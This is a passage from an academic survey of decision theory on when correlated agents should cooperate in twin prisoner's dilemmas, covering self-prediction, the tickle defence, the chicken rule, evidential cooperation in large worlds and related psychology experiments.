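So far the agent has assigned a probability to her own act. Spohn and Isaac Levi both deny that she should do this while she is still deciding, which Levi sums up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view she can estimate what she will choose next year, or what someone else will choose now, but not what she herself is choosing now.

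Spohn's 1977 argument concerns bets, which philosophers often use to measure probabilities. If someone will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, she gives rain a probability of 0.7. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, explains why the method fails for one's own options. Suppose defecting is worth 2 more to the agent than cooperating. Someone offers her a bet that costs 7 and pays 10 if she cooperates. She should buy it and cooperate, because she gains 3 from the bet and gives up only 2. But she should refuse a bet that costs 1 and pays 2 if she cooperates, because she would gain only 1 from it. If these decisions measured her probability of cooperating, that probability would have to be both at least 0.7 and at most 0.5. Her decisions depend only on how much she would gain from each bet, since she can win either one by cooperating.

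Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent who assigned probabilities to her own options would have nothing to decide. If she prefers one option to another, she would pay any price up to the full prize for a bet that she will choose it. If betting rates express probabilities, she is then certain that she will choose the one she prefers. The other is no longer a serious possibility for her, and so, Levi holds, no longer an option. A principle of rational choice is supposed to rule out some available options, but here it would have none to rule out. Levi grants that a person could have such probabilities without contradicting herself, but he thinks they would be useless to her in deciding.

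If Levi and Spohn are right, most of the tickle defence can't be stated. Jeffrey's version assumes that the agent becomes nearly certain of her choice before she acts, and Skyrms and Huttegger both model deliberation as a change in the probability of an act. Even Eells's argument from motives starts from the claim that, once the agent knows her beliefs and desires, the hidden cause makes no difference to the probability of her own act. She could still believe that the other agent's choice is independent of hers, but she would need another reason to believe it.

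The case for cooperating doesn't require an agent to assign a probability to her own act. The only probabilities the evidential rule uses are those of the other agent's act given each of hers. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote Ramsey's remark that one can have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having a definite degree of belief in the second. Rabinowicz thinks evidential decision theory could work with only such conditional probabilities, and Levi keeps them too. A cooperator can therefore agree with Levi and Spohn that she has no probability for her own choice. Foresight then can't lower d, because she has none about this choice.

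Hájek points out that if she is certain her twin will choose as she does, any probability she gives to his cooperating is also a probability of her own cooperating. So if she is to have no probability for her own choice while she deliberates, she can have none for his either. The same problem arises if the twin is imperfect. Suppose she thinks he would match her choice 80 percent of the time, whichever choice she made, and that she would match his 80 percent of the time, whichever he made. Rabinowicz gives two equations for deriving unconditional probabilities from four conditional ones of this kind, and with these figures the probability that she cooperates is exactly one half. To avoid having that probability, she must hold that her choice is evidence about his while declining to say how strong his would be as evidence about hers.

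Levi accepts consequences of this sort. He says that descriptions of Newcomb's problem typically give the probability of a choice given a prediction, while the agent needs the probability of a prediction given a choice. To get from one to the other, she needs probabilities for the predictions themselves, and together with the probabilities already given, these imply probabilities for her own options. Levi concludes that such cases are not proper decision problems. By the same reasoning, a twin dilemma described in this way would not be one either.

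Hájek rejects the whole view, because a deliberating agent usually has evidence about what she will do. She knows her past choices in similar situations, for example, and can sometimes feel a slight inclination, or "tickle", that no one else can detect. It would be odd if she could not assign a probability to her own choice when onlookers with worse evidence could. Hájek also denies that probabilities are the same thing as betting rates, because betting on an event can change how likely it is. He is confident that he will fall asleep on any given night, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it.

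Hájek argues against Levi that a rational agent needn't be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not yet have worked out which choice is rational, and until she has, the worse options remain possible for her. The evidentialist says the same about a twin who knows her motives and her decision rule but not her conclusion. Hájek adds that someone can be certain she won't do something and still be able to do it, just as a person who has settled on red wine can still order white. He also notes that game theorists already assign probabilities to players' own acts when they study trembles, which are small chances of choosing by mistake.

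James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, replied to Levi in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). As Liu and Price present his position, an agent's beliefs about her own decision are self-fulfilling. If she becomes more confident that she will decide to cooperate, that confidence is evidence that she will. She may therefore ignore other evidence about what she is likely to do, which Joyce calls evidential autonomy. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects that this argument relies on a flawed notion of justification. Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, since Joyce counts part of an intention as a belief and Levi's side doesn't. They consider evidential autonomy the more important idea and think both sides accept it.

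That idea does not settle what to do in a twin dilemma. If an agent may ignore the signs that she is about to cooperate, she need not treat defecting as a surprise, which somewhat weakens the tickle defence. But Price takes the agent's freedom to mean that her act is independent of everything except its effects, which makes d zero without any introspection. Fernandes reaches a similar result about the past in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*. On her account, if an agent deliberates properly, her decision is never evidence for a past outcome she is seeking, so it could not be evidence that a twin who chose an hour ago had cooperated.

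### Two ways of becoming surer

If Hájek and Joyce are right, the agent may become more and more confident that she will cooperate, and she then has to decide which of her other opinions to keep. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In free updating, the agent keeps her opinion of what each act would indicate about the world. In constrained updating, she keeps her opinion of how the state of the world affects her acts.

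The difference between free and constrained updating is large in the twin dilemma. Suppose she starts with no idea what the computation returns and a 1 in 100 chance of a tremble, so that d is 0.96. She then becomes 98.9 percent sure that she will cooperate. With free updating, d stays at 0.96. With constrained updating, d falls to 0.09, because she still thinks that she trembles once in a hundred games and so must have become 99.9 percent sure of the output.

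Free updating therefore keeps the correlation, but only by changing how likely she thinks she is to tremble. She began by giving herself a 1 percent chance of cooperating if the computation returns "defect", and she must now put that chance at 48 percent. That would be a strange conclusion about a clumsy hand, so constrained updating seems right here. Joyce says the free method suits an agent who thinks the state of the world places no limits on her choice, and the constrained method suits one who sees her choice as partly an effect of that state. He leans towards the constrained method but says he has no principled argument against the free one.

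A defender of the tickle defence needs something like constrained updating. Huttegger notes that fixed conditional probabilities conflict with Eells's idea, because the agent would then learn only about her act, not the attitudes behind it. A cooperator can also accept constrained updating, as long as her remaining doubt is about the computation she shares with the other agent, not about whether her hands will carry out her choice.

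### Keeping both options open

Some proposals for artificial agents avoid the problem by ensuring that no option has probability zero. Under the chicken rule, for example, an agent that can prove it will take a certain act does something else. If its proofs are reliable, the rule never takes effect, because a proof that the agent will cooperate would make it defect, and the proof's conclusion would be false. The agent therefore can't prove what it will do, so it can't rule out either option.

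The chicken rule prevents an agent from using a proof of its own choice to screen off that choice. In the blackmail case, an agent might argue that it already knows it will pay, that the researcher has therefore predicted payment, and that it may as well refuse. Under the rule, it can't know for certain that it will pay, and it still expects the researcher's prediction to be correct, so it pays. The rule thus keeps both the correlation that helps a cooperator and the one that costs the agent money. If the agent's proofs were unreliable, it might also prove that it won't do something disastrous and then do it because of the rule.

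The chicken rule also only stops an agent from proving what it will choose. The agent could still be 99.9 percent sure it will cooperate, and it would have to work out what defecting would indicate about the other agent. For twins, the rule itself partly answers this. If it ever made one twin defect, it would make the other defect too, because both would have found the same proof.

Forced exploration is simpler. The agent occasionally chooses at random, so each act has some positive probability. Soares and Fallenstein mention inducing uncertainty in this general way and call it unsatisfactory. In the twin dilemma, the design of the random device determines how strongly the two agents' choices are correlated. Suppose the agent is certain what the computation returns, but in 2 percent of games she tosses a coin instead of following it. If her twin does the same independently, the random choices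 are private trembles, and d is 0. If they explore in the same games but toss separate coins, d is about one half. If they also share the coin, d is 1.

With the dollar payoffs, independent exploration at this rate costs each of two otherwise cooperative twins $9,990 on average. If they also conclude from it that their choices are unrelated, and so defect whenever they aren't exploring, each loses about $979,000 more.

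### What each position needs

Eells's and Jeffrey's arguments require that the agent have probabilities for her own acts and that an unexpected act most likely be a slip that is hers alone. Jeffrey's test of ratifiability builds in the second assumption, because the agent holds her decision fixed and considers what a failure to carry it out would show. This assumption is reasonable if she has finished thinking and might still press the wrong button, but much less reasonable if she is predicting how her thinking will end, because an unexpected act is then more likely to come from a mistaken prediction than from a slip.

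To justify cooperating, an evidential theorist needs it to be likely enough, given the payoffs, that an unexpected defection would mean the shared reasoning came out differently. Alternatively, she can side with Levi and Spohn and refuse to predict her own choice. But then she has to take the two conditional probabilities as given, and the defender of independence can ask why they should differ.

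Functional decision theorists don't need to settle what an unexpected act would show about the other agent, because they intervene on the output of the computation without asking what would explain a defection. They still need to explain how to intervene on an output when the agent is certain of it. Causal decision theorists defect in all of these examples, because no explanation of an unexpected act gives that act any influence over the twin.

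An updateless agent uses the correlation she assigned between her choice and the other agent's at a time when she could not yet foresee her own choice. This works if there was such a time. If she has always been certain what the computation returns, her earlier beliefs give the same undefined ratio, and she must still say what it would mean for her to have chosen otherwise.

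## How much correlation survives between agents who are only somewhat alike

Two agents who are somewhat alike may share a temperament and perhaps also a way of reasoning. Self-knowledge can screen off the correlation that comes from temperament, but it may leave the correlation that comes from reasoning. An agent who has examined herself can therefore lose most of the correlation but not all of it. Whether she should still cooperate depends on how much is left and on the payoffs.

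### A mixed case

Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability r of 0.1 that the other agent runs the same procedure as she does on this problem, in which case he will choose as she does. If he doesn't, he still shares her hidden trait, and each of them independently acts on it nine times in ten. Her choice gives her no evidence about which of these is true, and she doesn't yet know what her procedure will conclude. This combines the shared-procedure model with the hidden-trait model, and the correlation is a weighted average:

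d = r + (1 − r) × (d from the trait alone)

Before she looks into her own mind, the trait alone would give a d of 0.64, so d is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64, or about 0.68. Once she knows her trait, the second term disappears and d falls to 0.1.

| Credence in the cooperative trait | d from the trait alone | d in the mixed case | Choice at a threshold of 1/3 | Choice at a threshold of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
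| 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.676 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.8 | 0.532 | 0.579 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.95 | 0.252 | 0.327 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 0.99 | 0.066 | 0.159 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | Defect | Cooperate |

Full knowledge of the trait removes about 85 percent of the correlation. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, this changes her choice from cooperating to defecting. Before she learns her trait, she expects 1.51 from cooperating and 0.49 from defecting. After she learns that she has the cooperative trait, she expects 1.73 from cooperating and 2.43 from defecting. With the dollar payoffs, she still cooperates after learning her trait, because she expects $910,000 from cooperating and $811,000 from defecting.

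Once an evidential theorist knows her trait, only r matters. Eells's conclusion fails for her if r is above one in three in the first game, or above one in a thousand in the second. With r at 0.1, the conclusion holds in the first game and fails in the second. The figure of 0.1 is invented, and nobody has measured r for real people.

### What other people's choices have already revealed

Paul Christiano, who argues for updateless choice, considers a prisoner's dilemma between complete strangers. Two civilisations see each other through a wormhole, once, and each sends one person to play. A player who cooperates accepts a 1 percent chance of dying. A player who defects gives the other a 2 percent chance of dying. Cooperating costs half as much as it gives, so the threshold c/b is 1/2. (A player who cares about the stranger has a further reason to cooperate. If she values his survival at a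 fraction K of her own, she should cooperate when d + K is above 1/2.)

Christiano finds d very hard to estimate in this case. It is probably not zero, because both players have left their ordinary lives to spend a day deciding how to treat an alien, so their deliberations have something in common. But it may be extremely small, because each player has already seen some of other people's choices, and that evidence screens off much of the correlation.

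This kind of screening requires no introspection. In Jeffrey's urn model, an agent who has watched a thousand other players has a d just below the threshold for the dollar payoffs, even if she knows nothing about her own motives.

But watching a crowd removes only the correlation that comes from what she and the other agent share with the crowd. If the two of them have studied the same arguments about the prisoner's dilemma and hardly anyone else has, she can learn little from the crowd's behaviour about what those arguments will lead either agent to choose. So Christiano's point gets weaker the more alike the two agents are, from strangers to twins.

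Christiano also describes a way for d to be large between agents who are not alike. The other player may be able to predict her, and may cooperate only with people he expects to cooperate. Her choice is then evidence about his prediction, and therefore about his choice. Their similarity matters less here than how well he understands her. Christiano doubts that this alone gives people much reason to cooperate, because it requires far more skill at predicting others than anyone now has.

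### How easily a link between two decisions breaks

In a 2023 essay, Jim Buhler argues that two agents' decisions are linked far less often than advocates of cooperation assume. He thinks the agents need compatible decision theories and must process information in the same way, so that the same evidence would lead both to the same belief about whether their decisions are linked. They must also have seen compatible evidence. Even if two people both accept evidential decision theory, one might still defect because she has seen no sign that the other resembles her.

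Buhler thinks human beings seldom meet these conditions, because small things affect what they conclude. The same fact may persuade someone on one day and not on another, depending on her mood or on the voice and status of the person who tells her. Even two versions of her on different days might not be linked. Buhler says that if he faced a prisoner's dilemma on an ambitious day, he would look for reasons to think that he and the other player are linked. On a lazy day, he would assume that they are not, decide that the matter isn't worth his time, and defect.

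Believing that your choice is linked to another player's doesn't create a link. If the other player is a machine that always cooperates, an agent who mistakes it for her twin will cooperate too, and will give up c for nothing. Her choice is still right by the evidential rule, which uses her own probabilities, but those probabilities were badly wrong.

To keep the argument simple, Buhler treats a link as either present or absent, which makes fragility look more damaging than it is. Suppose each agent follows a shared line of reasoning with probability f, and otherwise follows her mood, which is effectively a coin toss. If the agent has no idea what the shared reasoning will recommend, or whether she will follow it, d is f². When f is 0.5, d is 0.25, which is too low for a threshold of 1/3. When f is only 0.1, d is 0.01, which is still ten times the threshold for the dollar payoffs. For d to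 fall below 0.001, each agent would have to follow her mood about 97 times in 100. Buhler therefore gives a good reason to expect d to be small between ordinary people, but a small d does not defeat the case for cooperating if the other agent's cooperation is worth vastly more than what one gives up by cooperating.

### Small correlations with very many agents

Oesterheld accepts that most correlations are weak, but replies that there may be very many of them. The paper that contains the gum case and the postal worker is mainly about this idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it contains enormous numbers of reasoners who can never affect one another, and some of them will have thought about the evidential argument. Each of these can pursue only her own aims or also help the others with theirs, and her choice is evidence about what the rest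 will do.

Oesterheld imagines someone deciding whether to cooperate when 99.99 percent of other agents have no correlation with her on this question, perhaps because they have never heard of the argument. If a billion remain, and her cooperating makes each of them 1 percent more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more cooperators. Oesterheld thinks it implausible, as a general rule, that her cooperation would be a sign of other agents' defection. If she learns that one randomly chosen agent cooperates, she should raise her estimate of how many others do, if only slightly.

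Large numbers don't remove the threshold, however, and a simple model shows what effect they do have. In the model, each agent has an aim that extends to distant places, such as increasing happiness in the universe. She can spend her resources on that aim, producing value c, or on something generally useful, producing a total value b divided evenly among everyone's aims. A small fraction of agents share her aim.

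If her choice is to cooperate, this is evidence that some agents with other aims will cooperate, which is good for her aim. It is also evidence that some agents who share her aim will cooperate, and her aim then loses most of what they would have spent on it. Let d_other be the correlation with an agent who has a different aim, and d_same the correlation with one who shares hers. When the numbers are large enough, her own resources hardly count beside those of all the agents she is correlated with, and the rule is approximately:

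cooperate when d_other / d_same > c/b

For example, suppose there are a billion agents, 1 percent of whom share her aim, and c is 1, b is 3, d_same is 0.0001 and d_other is 0.00005. Her cooperating is then evidence of about 1,000 more cooperators who share her aim and 49,500 who don't. Her aim gains about 1,485 from those who don't share it, and loses about 971 because she and those who do share it cooperate. Both correlations are thousands of times smaller than 1/3, but cooperating is still better because d_other is half of d_same. If d_other were 0.00002, her aim would gain only 594, less than it loses, and she should defect.

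Oesterheld says it doesn't matter if cooperators also benefit many free riders. This is true in this model as long as free riders are equally common among agents who share her aim and those who don't, because they then lower both correlations by the same proportion.

In this model, the argument usually fails for an agent who wants only money for herself. No one else shares that aim, so each distant cooperator brings her only a billionth of b, and she is back to comparing d with c/b. Christiano agrees that the size of the universe is irrelevant to someone who cares only about what happens to her personally. The exception is a gift that isn't used up by sharing, as in Hofstadter's game, where a cooperator gives $2 to every other player. In an ordinary two-player dilemma, agents elsewhere can't compensate for her weak correlation with the other player.

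### Correlation with agents who want the same thing

A more recent objection concerns the ratio of the two correlations. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, an essay that goes back to 2023, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, d_other is small compared with d_same, and cooperating mostly gives an agent evidence that her allies are giving their resources away.

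In a separate comment on functional decision theory, DiGiovanni explains why correlations between agents with different values might be rare. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory. They take shortcuts when estimating expected payoffs and choose which features of a situation to represent. Two agents are very unlikely to use exactly the same shortcuts unless they are exact copies. But exact copies have the same values, so they may need to coordinate but have nothing to trade.

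Buhler reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the agents. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike are probably related, because unrelated species seldom evolve such a close likeness. Similarly, if two agents' reasoning is linked, the link probably comes from shared genes, experiences or design, which also shape their values. Nearly everyone would say that a woman who has just eaten lunch is more likely to be linked to herself before lunch than to a random believer in the evidential argument somewhere in the universe.

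Oesterheld had anticipated part of this objection. An agent who follows evidential decision theory can have any values, so agents who share the theory needn't share aims. Buhler answers that a shared theory is only one of the conditions for their choices to be correlated, and that the others are much harder to meet.

DiGiovanni's argument from approximation is convincing against a functional theorist who thinks two agents' choices are linked only if the agents compute exactly the same function. It is weaker against an evidential theorist, who needs only some evidence about the other agent. For example, two people who use different shortcuts to divide 507 by 13 will usually still get the same answer. But this example applies to the prisoner's dilemma only if different methods tend to reach the same answer there too, and people who have thought hard about the dilemma don't agree on one.

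The objection also affects evidential cooperation in large worlds far more than it affects the twin dilemma. Two selfish twins have the same values in the sense that each wants money for herself, but they want it to go to different people, so each still has something to gain from the other's cooperation. Their close resemblance makes their choices strongly correlated without removing this conflict. The conflict disappears only for agents who care about the same outcome wherever it occurs, such as two people who both want less suffering.

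DiGiovanni has since written that the case against evidential cooperation basically holds up but matters less than other problems. Buhler was more cautious, warning when he published his own essay that he disagreed with some of it and that DiGiovanni had made the same case better.

### Replies from the defenders

The FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* also answers the objection that the argument resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates someone's decisions. According to the FAQ, small correlations with many agents are different because the total effect is nearly certain. If an agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being linked to each of a billion others, she can be almost sure that she is linked to about a million of them. Her situation would resemble Pascal's mugging only if she had a small chance of being linked to all of them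 and was otherwise linked to none.

The FAQ seems too quick to dismiss this second possibility as unlikely for anyone who isn't very confident in causal decision theory. If Buhler and DiGiovanni are right that reasoning seldom links agents with different aims, that holds for agents everywhere. So someone who gives them a 99.9 percent chance of being right has a small chance of being linked to very many agents and a large chance of being linked to almost none. An agent who simply maximises expected value would treat the two possibilities alike, but one who distrusts long shots would not.

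Another difficulty is that distant agents don't choose between two acts labeled "cooperate" and "defect". One may be deciding how to spend money and another how to design a machine. The FAQ mentions unpublished work arguing that this problem makes the whole idea irrelevant, but takes a more optimistic view. It suggests that many agents will see the same abstract option of committing to promote the combined values of everyone who makes that commitment. A commenter calls this assumption a huge crux and is not convinced by it. The similarity of two agents' options, like that of their reasons, depends on how loosely one describes them.

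A second commenter notices a circularity. Suppose two agents were similar until one took up the evidential argument, which the other has never considered. If she acts on the correlation between them, she may break it. She therefore has to ask whether the outcome of her reasoning, including this step, is still correlated with the outcome of his.

Even agents whose choices are strongly correlated would have to work out what counts as a fair compromise between their aims. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which the parties are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. The problem doesn't arise in the plain prisoner's dilemma because there is only one way to cooperate.

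### Predictions that are never tested

All these arguments depend on d having a correct value. Martín Soto doubts that it has one when agents reason about each other's reasoning.

An estimate of d rests on two conditional predictions, one for each act, but the agent performs only one act and so can check only one prediction against what happens. Experience therefore does much less to correct her predictions about choices that nobody makes than her predictions about things like the weather, where she finds out if she was wrong.

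Suppose the threshold for cooperating is 1/3, and two agents disagree about d, which is how much likelier one is to cooperate if the other does. The first puts d at 0.4 and cooperates, while the second puts it at 0.2 and defects. Because the second agent only sees what the first does when he defects, he can keep defecting in such games, and losing by it, without ever seeing evidence that his estimate was wrong.

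In one of Soto's examples, two agents, Alice and Bob, can read each other's programs but can't work out everything the programs will do. Alice considers making a commitment that would help them cooperate. From her experience with other programs, she predicts that Bob would respond badly, so she doesn't commit. Bob would have responded in kind. He is surprised that she made no commitment, and they fail to cooperate. Because Alice never committed, her prediction was never tested, so neither of them learns from the failure.

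Soto notes that this can continue indefinitely even for a logical inductor, an idealised program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as proofs come in. Two such programs could become arbitrarily accurate about real mathematics and still disagree about what would follow if one of them had chosen differently. Forced exploration would test the neglected predictions but could also disrupt successful cooperation. Talking might not help either, since Bob has to interpret what Alice's words imply about what she would do in situations that may never arise.

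Soto thinks that highly capable agents will probably judge such conditionals similarly enough to coordinate. He puts the chance that superintelligent systems fail to coordinate because they judge them differently at about 20 percent, if coordinating is all they are trying to do. He also thinks experience supports the belief that a near-copy will do as one does. The worry is therefore most serious for agents who are only somewhat alike. Twins can agree that d is close to 1 and strangers that it is close to 0, but between these extremes two careful people could settle on 0.4 and 0.2 and have no way to find out who was right.

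### How people reason in experiments

Some psychologists have tested whether people treat their own choices as evidence about others. *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) describes an experiment in which 80 Princeton students played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a different opponent in each game. In some games, the experimenters told the students what their opponent had chosen before the students made their own choice. Students cooperated 3 percent of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16 percent when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37 percent when they didn't know.

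If players who didn't know the other's choice had weighed the two possibilities and responded to each as they did when they knew, they would have cooperated between 3 and 16 percent of the time. Many students defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know. This pattern violates the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would make the same choice whether or not something is true should also make it when she doesn't know. Shafir and Tversky regard it as a failure to think through the consequences of each possibility. They call such reasoning quasi-magical, because people act as if they could influence the other player's choice without really believing that they can, and they interpret people's choices in Newcomb's problem the same way.

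But the pattern is also what evidential decision theory would recommend to a player who sees the opponent as similar to herself. If she knows what he did, d is zero and she should defect, but if she doesn't know, d may be large enough to justify cooperating. An evidential theorist accepts the sure-thing principle only when the choice gives no evidence about which possibility is true. Whether these choices are a mistake therefore depends on which decision theory is right, and the percentages can't show that.

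In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found a similar effect in voting. They asked students to imagine supporting one of two parties in a close election with millions of voters. Some read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. Others read that it would depend on voters who supported neither party. A single vote had the same tiny effect in both versions. Yet students in the first group, where people like them would decide the election, were more willing to vote and more inclined to take their own voting as a sign that their party would win.

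Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* endorses the same reasoning. It interprets the familiar argument that democracy would collapse if nobody voted as an argument from correlation with people who share the voter's views. In the philosophical version of this dispute, *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) points out that people who call a single contribution to a large collective effort pointless nearly always count only the effects that depend on that contribution, as causal decision theory does.

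Oesterheld's point about reasons applies to the voter. If she would vote only because of the evidential argument, her vote is a sign that others who accept that argument will vote too, but few voters have heard of it. If she votes from a sense of duty that millions share, her vote may be stronger evidence of what they will do, but only if she didn't already know how strong that sense of duty was.

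Another experiment in the 1984 article comes closer to the tickle defence. Quattrone and Tversky had students hold an arm in painfully cold water, exercise, and then repeat the test. Before the second test, they told some students that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. Most students changed their times in the direction that would indicate a healthy heart, although doing so couldn't make their hearts healthier. Most also denied having tried to, and those who denied it usually concluded that their hearts were healthy, while those who admitted it usually did not. For the students who knew why their times had changed, the change had lost most of its value as evidence, as Eells would expect.

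That result supports the psychology of the tickle defence in a case where the hidden cause is medical. It doesn't show how self-knowledge would affect the correlation between agents who reason alike, since the state of a student's heart doesn't depend on what anyone concludes.

Inferring how people reason from whether they cooperate is also risky. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer and told them what strategy it would follow. The players had nobody to be kind to, and nobody similar whose choice they could predict from their own. Even so, only 1 to 3 percent behaved exactly as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3 to 8 percent did so at least 95 percent of the time. Some of the unexpected cooperation in one-shot games may likewise be error.

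The experiments give a prospective player some information about the size of d. Someone who has read that 37 percent of students cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice already has evidence about the whole population, so if she plays against a student she knows nothing else about, her own choice should hardly change her estimate of what he will do.
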